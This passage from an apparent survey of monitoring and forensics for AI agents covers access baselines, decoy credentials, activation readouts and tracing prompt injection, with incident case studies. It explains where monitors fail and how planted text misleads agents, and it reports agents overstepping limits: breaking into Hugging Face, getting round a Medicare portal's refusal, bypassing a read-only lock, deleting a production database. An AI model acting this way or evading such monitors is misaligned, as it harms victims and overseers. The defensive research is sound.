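Fayyazi and colleagues' test, CAPE-Bench, contains pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as the status of a ticket, which decides whether an action is authorised. They prove that any monitor must flag both versions equally often until the agent reads that fact, because everything the monitor could examine is the same in both. The monitor's measured AUROC at this stage was 0.48 to 0.51, about what guessing would give.

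If an attack leaves exactly the same log lines as a harmless run, no method of scoring those lines can flag one without flagging the other. Telling them apart requires information from another source, such as who received an emailed record.

Wagner and Soto argued in 2002 that an attacker who knows what a detector accepts as normal can disguise an attack to match it. In 2026, researchers simulated insiders who similarly adapt their behaviour to monitoring.

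A baseline can limit a theft it never detects, because the attacker has to keep the access looking normal. If an attacker can take only one extra record per ticket without being noticed, the shop's sixty tickets a day yield sixty records, and copying all 200,000 customer records would take about nine years. This limit doesn't protect against someone who needs only a single record, such as a customer's former partner looking for her address.

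Harmless software can also look exactly like the activity a monitor is meant to detect. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find AI agents that employees had installed on Windows computers without approval. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service open while it runs commands, but so does an ordinary package installer. Canale and Soulis call such a program a behavioural twin if its only difference from the agent is that it connects to a service that isn't AI.

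Researchers ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one computer, five times each. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. The researchers' own detector also checked which service each program was connecting to. It flagged none of these lookalikes and found every agent in most of the runs.

This extra evidence is easy to miss. For providers that share network infrastructure with other services, the detector could identify the service only during the one to five minutes that Windows kept its name. It detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. The test was too small to give reliable rates, and it measured detection of agents rather than of attacks on them. But the shop has the same difficulty with the refund audit and a bulk theft. Because both can involve identical reads, the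 shop would need to know who requested them, rather than more detail about the reads, to tell the two apart.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or key that no legitimate task needs. If it appears in an agent's output or someone tries to sign in with it, something is probably wrong. This is true whatever the agent normally reads, so a security team can use a decoy without any history of past access.

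Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put decoy credentials in the model's context, where planted text might persuade the agent to reveal them. They stored the tools' real credentials separately and used a program to search the agent's answers for the decoys. By itself, this search caught 30% of single-message attacks, with a reported false alarm rate of 0% on 1,000 harmless prompts.

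At 10,000 runs a day with 10 attacks, the decoys would catch about three attacks and might cause no false alarms. But finding no false alarms in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%, or 30 a day. In that case, as few as 9% of alarms could be real attacks.

Suppose the attacker can see some real credentials among the decoys and picks one at random. Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of catching the theft as:

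`P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)`

Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of decoys, and β is the chance that the search misses a decoy in the output. With one real credential, three decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is about 74%. It falls towards zero if something reveals which credential is real, such as a note identifying the key that the payment tool uses. The decoys also have to look real, so the researchers generated them with a statistical model of each credential format.

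An attacker can also extract a credential in pieces over many messages. In 50 synthetic conversations with this kind of slow leak, decoys caught 6% of the attacks. A separate monitor that estimated how much had leaked over the whole conversation caught 90%, with no false blocks. It missed attacks that ended before its running total reached the limit.

Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. Their program doesn't search the arguments of tool calls, which is a serious gap because agents mostly use credentials there. The program would miss an agent that put a decoy into a request to an attacker's server.

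The shop could also put a decoy payment key in the support agent's configuration file, next to the real one. A thief who copied the file and tested both keys would trigger an alarm at the first sign-in with the decoy, before any unusual read. This would work against thieves who test credentials in bulk, but Chauhan and Revankar didn't try it.

A fake customer record is a less reliable decoy than a fake key. No ticket concerns the fake customer, so the support agent shouldn't normally open the record, but the annual audit would read it along with all the others. Neither decoy helps when planted text makes the agent send out one real customer's record, because the attacker never touches a decoy.

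### Readouts of the model's internal state

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what it has read and is about to write. A readout is a small formula that turns some of these numbers into a score. Developers fit it to examples so that permitted calls score lower than calls the agent should not make. The readout doesn't depend on which data the agent reads, so it might catch an attack that stays within the agent's normal scope.

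Fayyazi and colleagues took their readings after the agent had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call. They fitted the readout to CAPE-Bench, where agents sometimes do something they have just learned is not allowed, and then tested it on AgentDojo, with the threshold set so that 10% of harmless calls caused a false alarm. It flagged 7% of the calls caused by planted text with gpt-oss and 9% with Gemma-4, slightly less than the 10% that random flagging at the same false-alarm rate would catch on average.

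The agents' reasoning suggests that the readout missed injected calls because the agents believed the calls were authorised. The readout was trained to recognise when an agent believes an action is unauthorised, but the planted text carried the user's name, and the agents took it for a genuine request. gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the injected calls.

The researchers then refitted the readout on calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks. At the same 10% false alarm rate, it now flagged 88% of injected calls with Gemma-4 and 89% with gpt-oss. The harmless examples included calls by agents that had read planted text and ignored it, so the readout had to detect whether an agent had obeyed the text, not just whether it had read it.

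The researchers tested this on 68 tasks they hadn't used for fitting. Whenever the readout fired, they adjusted the model's internal state and had it write the call again. Attack success fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Attacks still succeeded at about half the original rate for Gemma-4 and more than half for gpt-oss.

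The 10% false-alarm rate is per call, not per run. If a harmless run has five calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41%. With 10,000 such runs a day, about 4,100 would trigger an alarm, so a readout at this threshold could be used only to select calls for a further check.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that some readouts trained to detect injections partly track how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. They can do well in a standard test because planted text tends to come at certain points in the conversation. But they cause false alarms on clean runs of the same tasks and on harmless text that resembles an injection.

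Adding such examples to the training data removed most of this error in applications the readouts had been trained on. In new applications, false alarms stayed lower, but the detection rate depended on the model and the threshold. A company should therefore expect to refit a readout for each application, using its own harmless runs.

Readouts also require access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models such as GPT-5 don't normally give their customers. Readouts can't detect a thief who sends requests with a stolen token, because the agent's model never processes those requests.

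### Combining detectors

A system with two detectors can raise an alarm when either one fires or only when both do. Chauhan and Revankar combined decoys with a filter that searches incoming text for attacks, and counted an alarm from either one. The filter alone caught 60% of attacks and the decoys alone caught 30%. Together they caught 82%, so the two mostly caught different attacks. The combined false alarm rate was 15%, the same as the filter's alone, which would mean about 1,500 false alarms a day.

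Requiring both detectors to flag a run has the opposite effect. Suppose a second detector checks the 343 runs that TraceAegis flags each day, and flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless runs. About 9 real alarms and 17 false ones would remain, raising precision from 3% to 34%. This holds only if the two detectors make their mistakes on different runs. Almost any detector that examines access would flag the refund audit, so a second one of the same kind would add little.

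A slow, expensive second check is practical because it is applied to few runs. In CAPE-Bench, a language model that read the agent's reasoning was about as good as the readout at recognising a violation just before it happened (AUROC 0.944 versus 0.941). But the language model took about 33 seconds per call, while the readout's own calculation took less than 20 microseconds. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore suggest using the readout on every action and sending only flagged actions to a model or a person.

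The researchers also tested a model as the second check. When they told it to refuse unclear cases, it blocked work that was allowed. When it could pass unclear cases to a person, it did so for 25% of 608 requests and kept nearly all of the protection. If that share held for the 343 alarms in the example, people would review about 86 a day. The test replayed recorded requests instead of running the model live. Also, an attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may be able to mislead a checking model that reads the same text.

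## Telling the causes apart after an alarm

An alarm from an access-scope baseline shows that a read was unusual but not what caused it. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare the alarm with other records, mainly the agent's trace. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that no security reporting standard exists for AI agents, so each company has to decide what evidence to collect.

Before changing anything, the shop should copy the trace, everything the agent read during the run, and the permissions and model version in force at the time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that a web page that diverted an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

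### Four questions in order

The investigator can first check where the request came from, because the log already records the address and client name. An unfamiliar address or client suggests a stolen token, but this check is not conclusive, since agents change servers and thieves can imitate agents.

The second question is whether the agent's trace contains the call. If it does, the agent made the call, not a thief using a copied token. If it doesn't, theft is likely, but the investigator should check whether another program shares the account or the agent acted through an unlogged path, both of which are harmless explanations. The investigator should also search the traces of the company's other agents, because one of them may have borrowed this account's credential.

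If the agent did make the call, the investigator reads everything that entered its context before the first unusual step, including documents and memories saved in earlier sessions. Every run of the support agent begins with a customer's text, so finding outside text isn't enough to show prompt injection. The text has to contain a request for the unusual access or a reason for the agent to attempt it. If the request came from a member of staff, the investigator also has to verify the person's identity.

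The last question is whether anyone recently changed the agent's permissions, model, instructions or tools. A recent change can explain why the access began when it did. But an excess permission may have existed from the start and gone unused until another tool failed.

An investigator shouldn't assume an attack without evidence of one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 72 incidents in which agents caused real harm. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injection. The 72 incidents include only harm from an agent's own actions, so they are a poor guide to how often tokens are stolen. Data was also lost more often than it was disclosed, and an attacker who reads data quietly may never appear in a public report.

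### One alarm with three possible causes

Suppose the shop's baseline raises an alarm because the support agent's account has read five rows of the API key table. The four questions could lead to any of three explanations:

| Question | Stolen token | Planted ticket | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual machine and client? | No, an unknown address and a general Python tool | Yes | Yes |
| Call in the agent's trace? | No, the agent was answering a question about a parcel | Yes, during ticket 8841 | Yes, during ticket 8850 |
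| Text that asks for the access? | None | The ticket contains a fake procedure for "confirming integration keys" | None, the customer only asks about a refund |
| Recent change? | None | None | The day before, an administrator added a tool that can query the whole database |

In the third case, the trace also shows that the payments tool failed twice before the agent switched to the new query tool. The agent was apparently looking for another way to reach the payment records.

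The database log would be the same for the planted ticket and the misconfiguration, except for the ticket number if the shop records it. The investigator can tell the two causes apart only by reading the two tickets and the list of recent changes.

All three reads succeeded because the account was allowed to read API keys, which customer support doesn't need. Excess permission therefore contributed even to the theft and the injection. When a report named several causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues chose the one closest to the agent's decision. Choosing one cause is sensible for counting incidents, but the shop should fix every cause it finds.

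### Tracing a call back to planted text

Reading a whole trace by hand is practical for a support ticket but slow for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, automate the search for planted text. Their program starts from the suspicious call, goes back to the last user request before it, and analyses the log between the two.

The program first builds a graph of the user's request and the data that successful calls returned or changed. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to infer which data led to each call. If the agent wrote that it was opening the key table because the ticket required it, the graph links the ticket to the key table.

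Next, the program works out what the request allowed. A request to send a report to an auditor also allows finding and reading the report, but not sending it to someone else. The program checks each call's action, target and conditions, such as an amount or a required confirmation, and marks calls that break any limit.

Finally, the program traces the marked calls back from the suspicious one. If they lead to outside content, it reports an injection and gives the log line where that content entered. Otherwise, it treats the deviation as a possible misunderstanding or error by the agent.

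Yao and colleagues tested the program on 300 attack logs from each of two datasets, which they mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls:

| Dataset | Attacks detected | Correct entry point of the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| InjecAgent | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Average | 97.3% | 94.2% |

Finding an attack's entry point is harder than detecting the attack. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, the coding agent Codex read the logs directly and detected 93%, but found the right entry point in only 70%. AgentTracer found it in 94%.

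The detection rate is weak evidence that the program can tell injection from other causes, because every suspicious call it had to explain came from a successful attack. A program that always answered "injection" would have scored 100%.

Agents also stray without an attack. Yao and colleagues examined 394 steps from 100 logs that contained no injection and found 25 real departures from the user's request. The program also wrongly marked 13 of the other 369 steps (3.5%) as departures. The researchers didn't run the final stage on these logs, so we don't know how often it would have wrongly attributed the agent's mistakes to harmless content.

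This could happen at the shop with ticket 8850. If the agent's reasoning cited the ticket as grounds for searching the database, the marked call would trace back to outside content. Under the published rule, this would count as an injection, even though the customer only asked about a refund. An investigator should therefore read the text that the program identifies as the cause before accepting its result.

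The method also depends on the log including the agent's reasoning. Replacing the links taken from that reasoning with the plain order of calls reduced detection from 98% to 78% and correct identification of entry points from 91% to 74%. AgentTracer also can't identify someone using stolen credentials, and it might match that person's read to an older, legitimate call of the same kind and explain that call instead.

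### Repeating the run without the suspected cause

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) advises treating forensic results as indicators of a cause, not automatic proof. A company can test a suspected cause by repeating the run with only that cause removed.

Wang, Alam and colleagues did this for reported incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, and the report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing a database. The researchers built two offline copies of the situation, one where the software tests used the production database and one where they used a temporary database. Current models deleted the production records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it, which supports the reported cause.

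The shop could process ticket 8841 in a test copy of its systems, using the fake procedure in some runs and harmless text of the same length in others. It should run each version many times, because the model may choose differently each time. Even if the agent never opens the key table in 15 runs, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as about 20%.

Failing to reproduce the incident by replaying a ticket is only weak evidence that the ticket was harmless, especially if the shop has changed models since the alarm. In the main tests by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 11 of the 12 incidents rebuilt in their prompt-injection simulation didn't recur, though the researchers used current models, which weren't necessarily the ones in the original incidents.

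### Recognising the model behind the calls

If the address and client name prove nothing, an investigator might try to recognise the agent by its behaviour. Several groups have shown that behaviour can reveal which model or agent software is running, but none of them were trying to detect stolen tokens.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied what websites can learn about visiting agents from their clicks and timing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents six small test tasks to check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that identify the models and software attackers use. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) examined what an eavesdropper can infer from network traffic between users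 and agents.

| Study | Result among known candidates | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Up to 96% F1, 14 models | Near chance when the software around the model changes |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | 91% to 99% accuracy, 24 models | About 80% balanced accuracy when unknown models are included |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 90% to 92% accuracy, 15 models | 36% to 54% from behaviour alone |
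| *Exposing LLM User Privacy* | 0.87 macro-F1 | 0.85 macro-F1 when unknown agents are included |

Pasquini and colleagues get most of their accuracy from decoys that ask each agent to name its model before giving it anything valuable. Most agents answer truthfully. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, accuracy from the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The researchers could also tell four kinds of agent software apart with 92% accuracy, partly by how long each one waited for a slow reply.

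To detect a stolen token, the shop would have to decide whether a caller is its own agent or someone it has never seen. The studies did worse at this than at choosing among known candidates. Lugoloobi and colleagues' AUROC for recognising an unfamiliar model was only a little above 0.60 for most models, where 0.5 is guessing. They also needed many actions to identify known models. Their average macro-F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events and 0.72 after 100, so five rows from a key table would provide almost no evidence.

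Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour can't serve as an identity signal at all, because an agent may act differently each time it gets the same prompt. The accuracy figures show that this is too strong for recognising a model, but it holds for recognising the rightful user of a token, because a thief can run the same model in the same software. A match therefore wouldn't clear the caller. A mismatch could support a suspicion of theft, but the shop would also see one whenever it updated its own agent.

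The method of Wang, Xie and colleagues is more useful for the fourth question. If a provider silently replaced the model but kept its name, the shop's log would not show the change, but rerunning the six test tasks could reveal it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The shop should replace the five API keys whatever the cause, because they were read from the table and may have reached someone else. But replacing them only limits the damage, and the next step depends on what happened.

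After a theft, the shop revokes the agent's token and any refresh token that could produce a new one. It also has to find out how the thief got the token. If the support agent's configuration file is still being copied to a public repository, the replacement will leak in the same way. Binding the token to a key in hardware would prevent a thief from using a copy.

After an injection, the shop removes the ticket containing the planted text and looks for copies of the text in the agent's memory and in any documents the agent searches. The attacker may be able to open another ticket, so the shop also has to stop customers' text from triggering the same access.

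Finding a poisoned document can be difficult even after other causes have been ruled out. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research agent that wrote a report with false information. The analyst suspected an error by the model, a manipulated web page or a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base. The analyst could rule out the first two from the agent's log, but the log didn't show which part of the program had loaded the poisoned document. That left 1,518 places in the code, which would have taken hours to check by hand. If the program had logged the file name at the right place, the analyst could have told the user which file to delete.

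Cai and colleagues built a tool that found the right place in the code in all eight incidents they tested. However, it is designed for agents whose steps are fixed in code and doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step.

The remedy may also have to cover more than the call that raised the alarm. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a planted web page makes a coding agent register the attacker's login key and later clear its own memory. If only the memory clearing raises an alarm, the investigator has to trace the whole attack to find the key and revoke it.

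After a misconfiguration, the shop removes the query tool or limits it to the tables needed for support work. It then checks whether other agents received the same tool.

A wrong diagnosis can leave the cause in place while everyone believes that the problem is solved:

| Actual cause | Mistaken remedy | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket | Issue a new token | The attacker adds a reply, the agent reads the ticket again, and it opens the key table with the new token |
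| Planted ticket | Block only the key table | The next ticket asks for other customers' payments |
| Stolen token | Delete a suspicious ticket | The thief keeps reading |
| Excess permission | Issue a new token | The new token carries the same permission |
| Excess permission | Add a filter for planted instructions | The filter has nothing to find, and the agent repeats the read |

An investigator can easily mistake credential theft for prompt injection, because the support agent reads customers' messages all day and a search for an odd ticket shortly before the alarm will often find one. The investigator can avoid this mistake by first checking whether the agent's trace contains the call that triggered the alarm.

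If the trace is missing, the shop may not be able to determine the cause. It can then pause the agent, replace its token, set aside the tickets the agent read before the alarm, and remove its access to the key table. This delays replies to customers, but a wrong guess could let the attacker continue. Removing the access is the one measure to keep permanently, because it would have stopped the read in all three cases.

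## What access monitoring noticed in real incidents

The clearest public example of a data theft caught with an access baseline involved no AI agent. In June 2023, the US State Department noticed that somebody was reading its officials' email. The official account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions for the US government. The Board interviewed both the department and Microsoft, which ran the email service.

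### The State Department's mailbox rule

The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. Someone with such a key can forge a valid token for any account the key covers, instead of having to steal one. This key should have covered only consumer email, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with it also opened the mailboxes of companies and government agencies. The intruders got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained the key.

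The forged tokens passed the permission check, so the department needed another way to detect the unauthorized reads. It paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its analysts had used this log to list all the applications that read mailboxes in the department and to record how they normally used the email service. They had then written rules that raised an alarm when an application departed from this baseline.

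On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security centre noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day, a rule that the analysts called Big Yellow Taxi raised several alarms. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts rated the event as only moderately serious, but they investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they had established that intruders had read six accounts, including those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

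The baseline's coverage of applications as well as network addresses mattered because the intruders sometimes worked from servers near their targets, probably to blend in. They still couldn't avoid leaving entries in the mailbox log. The US cybersecurity agency CISA checked this by imitating the theft with its own test tokens, and concluded that the intruders' reads must have created MailItemsAccessed entries.

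According to the dates the department gave the FBI, the intruders were in its mailboxes from 13 to 20 June. The department therefore noticed the first anomalies about two days after the first read, but the theft continued for several more days because the department couldn't withdraw Microsoft's key. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. They had been reading other victims' mail since at least 15 May.

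The same group also read mail at the Commerce Department, which didn't have the premium log and learned of the theft from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the access to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June. Buying the log wouldn't have been enough, because an organisation also had to analyse it. The Board heard that few did so in detail and that smaller ones would find this difficult.

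Microsoft identified the forgery by comparing the tokens with those its own login system had issued. Valid tokens come only from that system, and it hadn't issued these. The online shop would be making a similar comparison if it looked for a payment read in the support agent's trace and found none. Once Microsoft had withdrawn the key, nobody had a legitimate reason to use it, so any token signed with it pointed to the intruders without any need for a baseline of normal use, as with a decoy credential.

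### Salesforce's notice about Gainsight

The Gainsight incident of November 2025 is closer to an AI agent's situation, because it involved applications that read company data through OAuth tokens. Customers install Gainsight's applications themselves and connect them to their Salesforce systems. *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces the advisory Salesforce posted on 19 November. Salesforce had identified "unusual activity" involving the applications that might have given outsiders access to some customers' data, and it revoked the applications' access.

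Salesforce, which runs the system holding the data, therefore noticed the activity and could stop it for all customers at once. But "unusual activity" doesn't specify what it detected. Ampcus Cyber, a security company, describes the signal as requests from network addresses that weren't on an approved list. If so, Salesforce compared the requests with a baseline written in advance, but this is one vendor's account of another company's detection.

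FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, later told its members' suppliers to check their logs for signs including bulk exports, unfamiliar addresses and unexpected client software. To recognise the first two, a company has to know what the Gainsight application normally does. Unexpected client software is sometimes easier to recognise. One client name on FINRA's list, "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", had already appeared in the Drift theft three months earlier, so a plain text search could have found it.

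The delay is also uncertain. FINRA asked companies to check their logs from 23 October, 27 days before the advisory. If the misuse started then, it lasted nearly four weeks before Salesforce stopped it. The period might include a safety margin, in which case the misuse started later.

### How Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that its models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions didn't match the goals of their tasks. For Hugging Face, this was an outside attack. The agents collected several of its internal credentials and used them to spread. Excessive permissions probably contributed too, since noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions a shared credential that belonged to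 "system:masters", the group with unrestricted rights in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company discovered an intrusion. Its software looks for anomalies in security records, and a language model separates real signals from everyday noise in the results. A combination of signals revealed the intrusion.

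The disclosure doesn't specify the signals. Anomaly detection implies some comparison with normal activity, but the unusual activity may have been new programs or network connections rather than data access. The case is good evidence that monitoring can catch an attack by AI agents, but weaker evidence for access-scope baselines, especially since the intruding agents weren't Hugging Face's own and had no past activity there to compare against.

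*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The first of these took place on other companies' systems. According to an excerpt skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

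Part of this delay may have come between the alarm and the response. The agents spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that alerts had previously taken longer to reach someone, though the disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alarm. The agents averaged nearly three actions a minute over the whole campaign, so at that rate they could take thousands of actions if a Saturday alarm went unanswered until Monday.

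Hugging Face then tried to find out what the agents had done using language models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A company that plans to use a language model to investigate alarms should therefore test it beforehand on logs that contain attack commands.

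OpenAI had run the agents, but it was slower to understand what had happened. Willison (2026) reconstructs the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI found out only then that it was responsible for the attack.

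### The Medicare portal

The other case from 2026 also involved an OpenAI agent, but the organisation whose data it read noticed nothing. For an internal test, the agent had to find information about public spending on medicines in Australia, and it tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused it access to certain information, and the agent got around the refusal.

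The cause was overreach, not a stolen credential or planted text. Coding agents also overreached in the constructed tests, where they bypassed a read-only lock, but this agent went outside its granted scope on another organisation's computer. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

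Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian time; the agent's access happened on 18 June in US time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
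| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident in a review that it started after the attack on Hugging Face. The review covered records of billions of past test and training runs. In October, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 processors to run the models that read it. The company was looking for actions that its users hadn't intended, which is closer to checking those actions against a stated purpose than to comparing them with past access. Reports of the case don't identify the signal that led OpenAI to this run.

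Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told the Australians. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". The email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat for a day and a half.

At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

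A baseline for each visitor would have been little help to Services Australia, since researchers and academics use the portal to look up all kinds of figures. A baseline for the portal's own program might have worked better. According to OpenAI's email, the agent made the server list its files, read parts of its settings, and create a small test file. A program that publishes statistics has little need to do these things at a visitor's request, so they could have stood out if someone had been recording them.

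OpenAI was better placed to notice because it had the agent's trace. If a written profile had limited the agent to published statistics, listing the files would have been a violation on the day it happened.

### Delays and alarm counts

The four discoveries differ most in who was watching and what they could compare:

| Incident | Cause | Who noticed | Delay | Comparison with normal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
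| Storm-0558 at the State Department | Tokens forged with a stolen key | The department | About two days | Yes, of the applications reading mailboxes |
| Gainsight | Misuse of the applications' tokens | Salesforce | Possibly up to 27 days | Possibly, but the signal isn't public |
| Hugging Face | Agents using collected credentials | Hugging Face | Up to about two and a half days | Some comparison, but perhaps not of data access |
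| Medicare portal | Overreach by an agent | OpenAI | Up to 54 days, then 29 more before it told the victim | None known |

The two short delays come from organisations that monitored their own systems and had people to investigate. By contrast, Cloudflare heard about the Drift theft from its suppliers eleven days after the attacker first signed in, and the thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks. Even two days would be too slow against an attack like the Azure theft linked to ARTEX, where the agent was taking secrets within five minutes.

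An incident caught by a monitor shows that monitoring can work, but not how often it works or how much work its alarms create. A security team choosing a baseline for its agents would need measurements from live use, including the number of agents, the length of the trial, the number of alarms per day and the share that were real. It would also need to know which attacks were found another way, because the baseline is known to have missed those.

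The accounts of the State Department and Hugging Face incidents lack these numbers. The Board mentions Big Yellow Taxi's earlier false alarms without counting them. If there were two a year, the rule was excellent and a smaller organisation could copy it, but if there were ten a day, the credit belongs mainly to the analysts who were still willing to investigate a moderate alarm. Hugging Face counts the attacker's actions but not its own alarms. The red-team trial of TraceAegis has the same gap.

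Vendors' claims about their own rules can't replace evidence of what monitoring detected during an incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic, which sells security monitoring, wrote that its existing rules covered the types of behaviour involved, and matched each stage of the attack to a rule. But Elastic did this after the attacker's steps were public, and a rule that matches a step may also match hundreds of harmless jobs. A fairer test would run the unchanged rules on several weeks of a company's logs, including the attack, and count every alarm.

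### Incidents missing from the public record

We can't calculate a detection rate from public incidents, because an incident becomes public only if someone notices and discloses it. Suppose baselines caught five of ten public incidents. If another forty incidents went unnoticed, baselines caught 10% of the total. If companies instead caught another forty with baselines and didn't disclose them, the rate is 90%.

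The Medicare breach could easily have gone unnoticed. It came to light because a different incident prompted OpenAI to search its records. An attack like EchoLeak would be even more likely to go unnoticed, because the agent's data access can look normal throughout.

Successful detections are missing from the public record for other reasons. A company that stops a thief before any data leaves may not have to notify anyone, and describing the rule that caught the thief would help the next one avoid it. The State Department's rule is public in such detail partly because the intrusion affected senior officials and led to a government review.

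An easily detected anomaly can remain unknown to the public for months. Between May and the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to DSEwiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Almost any baseline of edit volume would have flagged this activity, and the wiki's moderators started deleting pages in June. The public learned of it from the researchers in September.

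OpenAI had probably known earlier. According to Fortune (2026), the agents' activity stopped abruptly after addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and the researchers inferred that employees had found the problem and shut the agents down. OpenAI says it didn't disclose the episode because it was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may be a reasonable way to choose what to announce, but it means public incidents can't be used to count how often such episodes happen. OpenAI has since promised a disclosure framework and says the industry has no clear standard for such reports, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

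Limits on an investigation's scope can also keep things hidden. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. Such a rule would reveal incidents that companies keep quiet about, but not those that nobody has noticed.

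OpenAI's review could help estimate how many incidents go unnoticed. By October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It found these incidents in its own records, so the list doesn't depend on whether the victims' monitoring worked. If each organisation reported whether it had already noticed the intrusion, and how, the answers would give a detection rate for real incidents. That rate would cover only intrusions by OpenAI's agents that the review found.
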